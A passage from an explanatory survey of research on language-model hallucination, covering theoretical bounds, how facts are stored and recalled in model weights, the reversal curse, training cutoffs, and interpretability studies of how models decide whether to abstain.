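In their framework, which they take from Kalai and Vempala, all the training data is true. Every false statement is therefore new, and the hallucination rate cannot exceed the innovation rate. To show that the two rates are nearly equal, they need two assumptions:

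- Facts are rare. At most K of all possible statements are facts, where a "fact" is anything that the source of the training data can produce.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts.

Let |U| be the number of unseen statements. At most K of them are facts, so each has a probability of at most K/|U| of being one. If a model spreads its probability over many new statements, almost all of them are false. If it concentrates on one new statement, that one is almost certainly false. Das and Srivastava prove that, with probability at least 1 − q,

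hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(q|U|))

Here q is the chance of failure, which can be set anywhere between K/|U| and 1. With a million facts, a trillion unseen statements and q = 1%, the hallucination rate is at least 99.99% of the innovation rate.

Calibration affects this bound only indirectly, because a calibrated model must innovate whenever the training data is missing some facts. A miscalibrated model that innovates just as much has the same lower bound on its hallucination rate. The size of the training set doesn't appear in the bound either, so more data helps only if it makes the model innovate less or leaves few unseen statements that are false.

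The second assumption matters most, because it means the model has learned nothing about which new statements are likely to be true. Das and Srivastava also prove a version in which some unseen statements may be up to r times as likely to be facts as the average one. This replaces K with rK in the bound. In the example above, the guaranteed share of false statements falls from 99.99% to 90% when r is 1,000, and to zero when r is 10,000.

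The assumption fails for arithmetic. A program that can add will correctly output 48,213 + 7,966 = 56,179 even if no training text contains that sum. The calculator in OpenAI's example therefore innovates without outputting anything false. The near-equivalence of innovation and hallucination is convincing for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where the singleton-rate bound also applies, but much less convincing for anything a model can work out.

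Das and Srivastava's own test doesn't show how well the result applies to chatbots. They trained n-gram models on 2,350 short customer reviews and compared the share of outputs that were new with the share that judges rejected. The two shares were close for a human judge and for each of four language models acting as judges. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, which has little to do with whether it is true.

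Giving a language model a search tool does not necessarily stop it from hallucinating. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the documents available to the tool as an addition to the training data. The model can still hallucinate by producing statements found in neither these documents nor the original training data. They expect feedback on whether outputs are true to be more useful than search, since it could reduce hallucination while still allowing the model to innovate.

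### Valid output and full coverage

Other research examines whether a model can avoid invalid output and still produce the full range of valid output. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this as a game. The players share a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, each defined as an infinite set of valid strings. An adversary secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each step, an algorithm must output a valid string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and it receives no feedback on whether it was right. The algorithm succeeds if it makes no more mistakes after some finite point.

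Their main result is that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. This is surprising because E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that working out which language the adversary picked is impossible in general.

The algorithm succeeds by choosing strings from a narrow candidate language. Suppose the strings are positive whole numbers, and the candidates are all of them, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8. If the adversary has revealed 8, 16 and 24, all four candidates are still possible, but any other multiple of 8 is valid in every case. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains, the algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that fit the data, each contained in the one before. After n steps, it picks a string from the narrowest of these among the first n candidates on the list. Once the true language is in the chain, any string from a narrower candidate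 is also valid. However, the algorithm can miss much of the true language. If that language is the even numbers, an algorithm that outputs only multiples of 8 misses three quarters of it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether an algorithm could avoid this trade-off. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that no algorithm can for most infinite lists of candidate languages. An example adapted from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's account of Gold's result shows why. Let the candidates be "all integers from 0 up", "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on, together with "all integers". The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm's range of possible outputs covers the unseen integers from 0 up and nothing else. A successful algorithm must eventually reach this point, because "all integers from 0 up" could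 be the true language. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the range starts at −1, then reveals −2, and so on forever. The true language is therefore all the integers, but the algorithm never settles on it.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to random training examples and to any model that writes one token at a time. If a model's range of outputs eventually stops changing, the result holds even when the model is allowed to miss a finite number of valid strings.

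Under the theorem, a model fails if it gives any invalid string a probability above zero, even one in a trillion, so the result implies nothing about how often a chatbot must be wrong. The theorem also assumes that the model sees only valid examples. If the training data also includes invalid strings labeled as invalid, an algorithm can achieve both goals in the limit for any list of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback during post-training could provide these labeled examples.

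### The price of a lower error rate

More recent papers measure how much of the true language an algorithm covers. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), an algorithm that eventually stops making errors can always cover at least half of the true language on a long-run average, and no better general guarantee is possible. But for some lists of candidate languages, every such algorithm leaves arbitrarily long stretches of the true language almost entirely uncovered. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) adds that achieving the best local coverage when one language is the true one can require worse coverage when another is.

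Allowing some errors doesn't always improve coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a list of candidates for which no amount of hallucination improves it. For other lists, an algorithm cannot succeed at all below a certain hallucination rate, which can be any rate above zero depending on the list. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that algorithms that keep making occasional errors can do well at covering strings promptly, while those that eventually stop making errors cannot. How much errors improve coverage therefore depends on the list of candidates, and nobody has such a list for real-world facts.

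A model that abstains on arbitrary facts it has not learned avoids many errors and loses almost no correct answers. In the earlier example of ten birthdays, guessing the five it had not learned would give about 0.01 right answers and 4.99 wrong ones on average. Abstaining loses many more correct answers when the model has partial knowledge. If it has a 70% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions, abstaining on all of them avoids about 300 errors but gives up about 700 correct answers. The theorems do not show how many of users' questions are of each kind, or how well a model's probabilities separate them, so developers have to measure how much coverage they must give up to reach a chosen error rate.

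## Which facts does a model store, and which can it recall?

A language model can be wrong about a fact that its training data contained many times. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of asking a model which band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk. The correct answer is Oasis. A model that names another band has failed in one of three ways:

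- Its training data never contained the fact.
- The data contained the fact, but training did not store it in the weights.
- The weights hold the fact, but the question does not bring it out.

Ordinary tests count all three as the same error, and the singleton-rate bound covers only the first. The title of Calderon and colleagues' paper uses "empty shelves" for facts that a model never stored and "lost keys" for facts that it stored but cannot retrieve.

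### Rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how accuracy depends on the number of training documents about a fact. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

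Two checks count against the idea that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents, but changed little on those that had few, because the first model already did badly on them. The document counts are rough, since only about 60% of the documents checked by hand contained anything that helped answer the question.

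Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM models of different sizes and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on rare questions, although their introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller. Both figures are far beyond the sizes of the models they tested, so neither is reliable. The study also measured only whether models produced the right answers, so it could not show whether the rare facts were missing from the weights or were there but hard to retrieve.

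### How much the weights can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured storage more directly in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely options. A birthday, with 365 possible dates, takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits.

Each invented person has a gender, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer, all picked at random. There are 67,200 possible birth dates (including the year), 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, so one person's facts take

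log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

not counting the name. Because the facts are random, no pattern allows a model to store them in less space. The model's probabilities show how much it has stored. If it gives a person's true birth city a probability of 1, it has stored all 7.6 bits of that fact, and if it gives the city 1/200, it has stored none.

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3, when each fact came up 1,000 times in training, but they stored only about 1 bit when each fact came up 100 times. The result at 1,000 repetitions was nearly the same for several network designs. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training made almost no difference, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity by more than half.

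At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or 14 billion ÷ 47.6 ≈ 294 million of these biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. But most pretraining text comes from other sources, and low-quality text can reduce a model's capacity for useful facts. In another experiment, they mixed useful text with seven times as much "junk" text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. It fell by only a factor of 2 when a special token marked the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia. The table applies these ratios to a model with 7 billion parameters.

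| Training text | Bits per parameter | Biographies stored |
|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 294 million |
| Useful facts only, 100 exposures | 1 | 147 million |
| 100 exposures, with junk, useful text marked | 0.5 | 74 million |
| 100 exposures, with junk, nothing marked | 0.05 | 7 million |

These figures are rough, because the largest model in the main experiments had about 500 million parameters and real facts are less random than invented ones. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites another estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, but notes that both estimates come from particular dataset sizes and do not establish how capacity changes with the amount of data. Still, the surrounding text can matter more than the size of the model. Storage falls by a factor of 40 from the first row of the table to the last, with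 the same number of parameters.

Real models show a similar dependence on size. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, aiming for facts that can't be worked out from other facts. A typical example is the year an institution was founded. Even if a model can narrow it to between 1500 and 2025, specifying the exact year still takes about 9 bits. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation.

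Newer models did not recall rare facts significantly better than older models of the same size. On tests of reasoning, small models have quickly caught up with the larger ones of a few years earlier. If rare facts had followed the same trend, accuracy at a given size would have improved about ten times as fast as Li's best estimate, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that skills can be compressed but arbitrary dates can't. However, the study probably overstates the link between size and accuracy, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, and stronger models tend to be larger.

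Li's paper also gives an example of a partly stored fact. In May 2024, GPT-4o had stored the fact that Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university, exists, but it invented the names of the challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Partial storage is a natural source of hallucinations because the model has enough information to produce a plausible answer but not a correct one.

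### Getting a fact out again

A model can store a text without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li report that models trained on a single fixed biography of each person memorised the biographies word for word but answered almost no questions about them correctly. When each biography appeared in many wordings, with the sentences in different orders, the facts became easy to extract.

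This may be because the employer in a fixed biography always comes after the same birth date, city and university, so a model can learn to predict it from that whole string of words, while a question supplies only the name. If the order of the sentences keeps changing, only the name is always present before the employer, so the model learns to link the two. The extra wordings take up almost no storage. For the same total number of exposures, models stored nearly the same amount of knowledge when another language model had rewritten the biographies 40 times.

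Models also store other facts that they rarely or never produce in their answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. Then they ranked the answers by several methods. Some used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it was correct. Another used a small classifier trained on other questions to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activations. They paired each correct answer with wrong ones and scored each method by the share of pairs in which it ranked the correct answer higher.

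One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three of those pairs, while the classifier did so in all eight.

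The classifier's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score from output probabilities, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the candidates always included the correct answer, accuracy reached 32.0%. That last method is impractical because it requires already having the answer, but it shows how much the models' failure to generate correct answers limits accuracy. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, so the 40% gap doesn't measure the share of facts that better prompting would recover.

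### Storage and recall in larger models

Calderon and colleagues looked for the same gap in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. They tested whether each model stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. A fact counted as stored if most of the model's eight responses to either task were correct.

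Calderon and colleagues tested recall without showing the model the passage. They asked about each fact in the direction of the original text and in reverse, with two wordings for each direction, for a total of four questions. They counted a fact as recalled only if most responses to each question were correct. They ran the test both with and without letting the model reason before answering.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. But models like these failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning, and 11–12% even with it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share stored but not recalled grew with model size, reaching 40% without reasoning.

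These results change how the earlier work on rare facts should be interpreted. Calderon and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on facts from Wikipedia and compared the fifth from the most-read pages with the fifth from the least-read. The model had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Most of the difference in accuracy between popular and rare facts therefore came from recall rather than storage.

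The size of the gap between storage and recall depends partly on the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on one of two tasks, but recall required success on all four questions. The storage test also supplied a passage of about 100 words, which may sometimes have helped a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Developers are also likely to include even little-read Wikipedia pages in their training data, and other websites often copy them. Models store nearly all the Wikipedia facts, but not everything people ask about. On Li's hardest questions, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

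Rewording the question made no measurable difference in any of 104 comparisons. This does not contradict the biography experiments, which varied the wording of the training text. Facts from Wikipedia have probably already appeared in many wordings.

### The reversal curse

The direction of a question affects recall more than its wording does. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". They had GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions, paired them at random and fine-tuned models on the resulting sentences, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" (described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). When they prompted a model with the description, the correct name was no more likely to follow than random words.

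This happens because models are trained to predict the next token. In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the name comes first, so training rewards predicting the film from the name but not the name from the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that when a simplified network is trained in one direction only, the weights that would link the description back to the name remain at zero, and the correct name scores exactly the same as every other name.

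Changing the training can therefore help models recall facts in reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They point out that more data alone does not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will still appear in only one direction.

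These methods may just store the fact a second time. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training objectives on four reversal tests. Each objective worked only if the model had to predict the entity that originally came first. Measurements of the networks' internal representations also suggested that the models stored the two directions separately rather than as a single fact.

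In recent models, the reversal curse has shrunk from a complete failure to a moderate handicap, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. Part of the improvement since 2023 is probably due to the facts used in the tests, since real facts often appear in both directions somewhere on the web and Berglund's invented ones did not.

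On multiple-choice questions, the gap disappeared. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling one of them. A simpler possibility is that the models use only the forward association. If "Oasis" is one of the options, a model can recall where Oasis played its first gig and check whether that was the Boardwalk. Success on multiple choice is therefore compatible with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe.

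### Reasoning before answering

Writing out intermediate steps can help a model even with a question that takes only one step, such as the year of an award, though the reason is less obvious than it is for arithmetic. Calderon and colleagues found that in models designed for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but not directly recalled, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning also helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

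Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated the reasons with models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They used two sets of 1,000 questions, mostly single-step. SimpleQA Verified contains difficult factual questions, and EntityQuestions contains simple ones generated from templates. They measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model, and the advantage often grew with k, up to the limit of 100 samples. So reasoning produced correct answers that hardly ever appeared without it, rather than only moving already likely answers to the top.

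Reasoning helps partly because each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it has to answer, regardless of what the token says. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. Filler never matched real reasoning over the full range of k.

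The rest of the benefit comes from related facts that the model writes out while reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. Gekhman and colleagues then switched reasoning off again and put the facts from that list into the prompt, without the statement that identified the tenth king. The model still answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, the model named the seventh king.

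The model generates these related facts itself, so they can be hallucinations too. When every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, 41.4% of final answers on SimpleQA Verified were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. This does not prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because an attempt that starts badly could lead to both.

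Selecting only attempts whose stated facts were all true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But the checker used web search, and a developer with web search could often look up the answer directly.

Reasoning models do not fully use this ability by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that four such models recalled facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or coding. Further training that rewarded correct answers also improved their recall.

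### Training a model to recall

Reinforcement learning can also improve recall without any written reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They removed test questions about any fact in the training set, so the models could not improve by learning the answers. Accuracy still rose, with an average relative gain of about 27%. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.2% to 46.4%.

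The training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Before training, a model often needed 16 or 32 attempts to reach the accuracy it later achieved in one or two. With 256 attempts, accuracy was almost the same before and after training. Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each test question before training and looked at the questions the model initially got wrong. Training fixed about 84% of these errors when the right answer had appeared in at least 65 of the samples, but only 6–13% when it had never appeared.

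The most useful training questions were those whose correct answers never appeared in those 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training set, but training on them alone gave about 83% of the improvement from training on the whole set. The model makes many more than 128 attempts during training, so a rare correct answer eventually appears, and the reward then makes it more likely.

The three models did not improve meaningfully on SimpleQA, where they started with 4–5% of answers correct. Rewards cannot strengthen an answer that a model never produces. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) adds evidence that the gains come from better access to stored facts, since training on rare facts also helped the model recall common facts that it had previously failed to produce.

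### The training cutoff

A model cannot recall events that happened after its training cutoff, the date after which no new text enters its training data. Developers often state a single cutoff date, but this can be misleading. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used data from different periods. A model may also output a cutoff date that is too early and still make up events from long after its real cutoff.

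When asked about the period after their training cutoff, language models give both outdated answers and invented ones. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the two separately. Among the six small models in the study, Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, had the most errors of both kinds. It also had the longest gap between its cutoff and the latest years the questions covered.

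A model can also give an outdated answer when its weights contain the new one. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed the province of thousands of towns and villages. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models, some of them from late 2026, which province various old addresses belong to. At least 20 had learned about the reform, meaning that they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. But when asked only "Which province is this in?", 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of answers. Most named only the old province.

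Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question got most of these models to answer with the new province, and six did so 100% of the time. Putting today's date in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) worked less well. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. Reasoning alone did not solve the problem. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, it reduced the share of plain questions answered with only the new province from 51% to 9%, partly because the model now often named both provinces, with the old one first. With both reasoning and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone.

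Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may favor the old map because far more text describes it. The questions might also prompt the old answer, since they mention districts that no longer exist. When Phan and Nguyen asked about places by their new names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 usually put the new province first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of names that had existed before the reform. The study covers a single reform in one language, mostly with one run per question, so the exact percentages may not hold for other changes.

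The models also differed widely in how much of the reform they had learned. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer could name the new province for 68–84% of the affected places, but the new local unit for at most 4% of the renamed ones. News of the 34 provinces appears in thousands of articles, while the new name of a rural commune may appear in only a few.

### More parameters, more repetition, reasoning or lookup

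The best remedy depends on why the answer is missing.

| Failure | More parameters | More repetition in training | Reasoning first | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the data, or changed since | No | No | Rarely | Yes |
| In the data but not stored | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Stored but not recalled | Not reliably | Yes, in varied wordings | Often | Yes |

Storage is a large part of the problem for a small model. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters had not stored 23% of the Wikipedia facts, so better recall could not help with those. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, storing every remaining fact would add at most 5 percentage points to their scores on the same test, while perfect recall without reasoning would add several times as much. Developers of the largest models therefore have more to gain from training that improves recall, unless their users mostly ask about facts much more obscure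 than those in Wikipedia.

Where storage is the problem, more parameters can partly make up for less repetition, and vice versa. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, raising exposures to each fact from 100 to 1,000 doubled the bits stored per parameter. A model with twice the parameters would store the same total after only 100 exposures. Since training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the larger model would need about twice the original computation, while the extra repetition would need ten times. The larger model would also need more computation each time someone used it.

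Kandpal and colleagues expected only small gains from datasets five times as large. They also found that the same facts tended to be common or rare across five separately compiled collections of training text. A developer who wants a model to store particular facts would do better to repeat them in different wordings and mark the reliable sources than to collect more text.

Lookup is the only remedy that can help with all three failures, including facts that changed after the cutoff. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the models were at least as accurate on rare facts as on common ones. When a keyword search supplied three paragraphs instead, accuracy improved less, though still most on rare facts. Search engines also find common facts slightly more easily.

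Stored knowledge still matters when the documents disagree. Phan and Nguyen gave models both old and new passages about the Vietnamese provinces. Seven small models that had not learned about the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, and adding the date of each passage reduced that rate by at most 4 percentage points. Five models that had learned about it gave outdated answers 0–5% of the time, but they were also larger or came from other developers, which may explain some of the difference.

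Reasoning needs no outside source, but it takes time and computation, and most questions don't require it. In Calderon and colleagues' study, the leading models could access 10–20% of facts only through reasoning. Using reasoning only for those facts would require predicting, before the model answers, that direct recall will fail.

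## What happens inside a model asked about something it does not know?

A model asked where an invented basketball player was born may abstain or make up a city. Its internal activity often differs between real and invented names before it starts to answer. Researchers have had more trouble explaining why this difference doesn't reliably lead the model to abstain than detecting the difference itself.

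### Features, steering and circuits

While a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 numbers per token and updates them in 26 layers. In each layer, two kinds of component add to these numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while feedforward networks, made of thousands of simple units called neurons, work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final token into a score for each possible next token.

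A list of 2,304 numbers is also a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts, and researchers call these directions features. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of more entries, so each entry tends to correspond to one concept.

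A feature that is active whenever a concept appears may still have no effect on the output. Researchers test this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the feature while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

Here x is the list of numbers, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. A circuit is a group of connected features or components that together produce a behaviour.

### Known and unknown names

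This line of research began with Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They searched for features that were active for one group but not the other across all four types. The features that separated the groups best came from the middle layers. One known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan". An unknown-name feature was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan", and also on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", altered versions of a real film and song.

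Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made abstentions much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect on the abstention rate, but it could still cause a hallucination. For example, it made the model invent an answer to a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, on which the model had previously abstained.

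The unknown-name feature seems to affect recall as well as abstention. Some attention heads in later layers copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads give less weight to unknown names, and strengthening the feature made them give less weight to known names too. The intervention therefore also suppresses correct answers, and in one example the model abstained on a question about a famous basketball player.

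The steering was also strong, adding a vector with about twice the magnitude of the activation vector it changed. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Abstaining by default

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that could explain both abstention and fabrication. One example uses an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When the model continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and abstained.

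The researchers traced the abstention to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress it, and the model answers "Basketball".

If this account is right, strengthening the known-answer features should make the model fabricate a sport for Batkin. The researchers tried this, and the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes answered "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of answering correctly.

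The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened the active features enough, the model abstained. The known-answer features were inactive for Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, and the model abstained without intervention.

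This is a plausible explanation for some invented citations, and for errors about partly stored facts, such as the hacking contest whose challenges GPT-4o made up. But the evidence comes from a few prompts in one model and gives no estimate of how many hallucinations arise this way. Some interventions also failed, such as strengthening the unfamiliar-name features to make the model abstain on the question about Jordan. Those that worked often required making features much more active than they were on the original prompts. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

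Other models may not abstain by default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that some models in its tests often abstained on obscure names, while others always produced a confident-looking biography.

### Detection without control

A model can fabricate an answer about an invented name even when its internal activations perfectly distinguish invented names from real ones. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier could use the activations to separate the two groups without error.

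AUROC measures how well a detector separates two groups, as the probability that it scores a random example from one group higher than a random example from the other. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The output of a single attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests that the signal doesn't depend only on odd spelling.

Steering with these signals worked badly. When Galeone and colleagues added the direction that separated the two groups' average activity, the model fabricated more often. They built another detection direction from the output weights of typical opening words, such as "Unfortunately" for a cautious answer and "The" for a confident one. Adding it cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, and the model did not abstain on any of 50 real questions.

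The direction that produced abstentions was about 83 degrees from this second detection direction, where 0 degrees means identical and 90 means unrelated. Galeone and colleagues found angles of roughly 78 to 83 degrees in all four models they compared. But the angle does not predict whether steering will work for a given behaviour, so it does little to explain the problem.

Turning the steering direction 15 degrees towards abstention helped. The model then abstained on 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible ones, and wrongly abstained on 1.8% of real questions. These percentages come from only 30 questions for each kind of invented name and 55 real questions.

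Galeone and colleagues amplified an unknown-name feature by up to 50 times and saw no change in abstentions. This seems to contradict earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who got almost 100% abstention from such a feature in the same model. The features' locations may explain the difference. Ferrando's features separated names best from about layer 9, whereas Galeone's feature was in layer 22, after the main fact-copying heads in layers 18 and 20, where it may be too late to interfere with recall.

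Invented countries are also an easy case for hallucination detectors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling stored information, not whether its output is true. When a hallucination came from a learned but misleading association, the activity largely overlapped with that of correct answers, and standard detectors failed. The paper wrongly attributed to Karpathy may be an example, since both he and the paper are strongly associated with deep learning.

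### Amplifying the signal to abstain

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of unanswerable question: those about unsolved problems or future events, those accompanied by a passage that did not contain the answer, and those that needed several documents, one of which was missing. The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as what PGGB means.

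For each question, they calculated a margin just before the model produced its first token:

Δ = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

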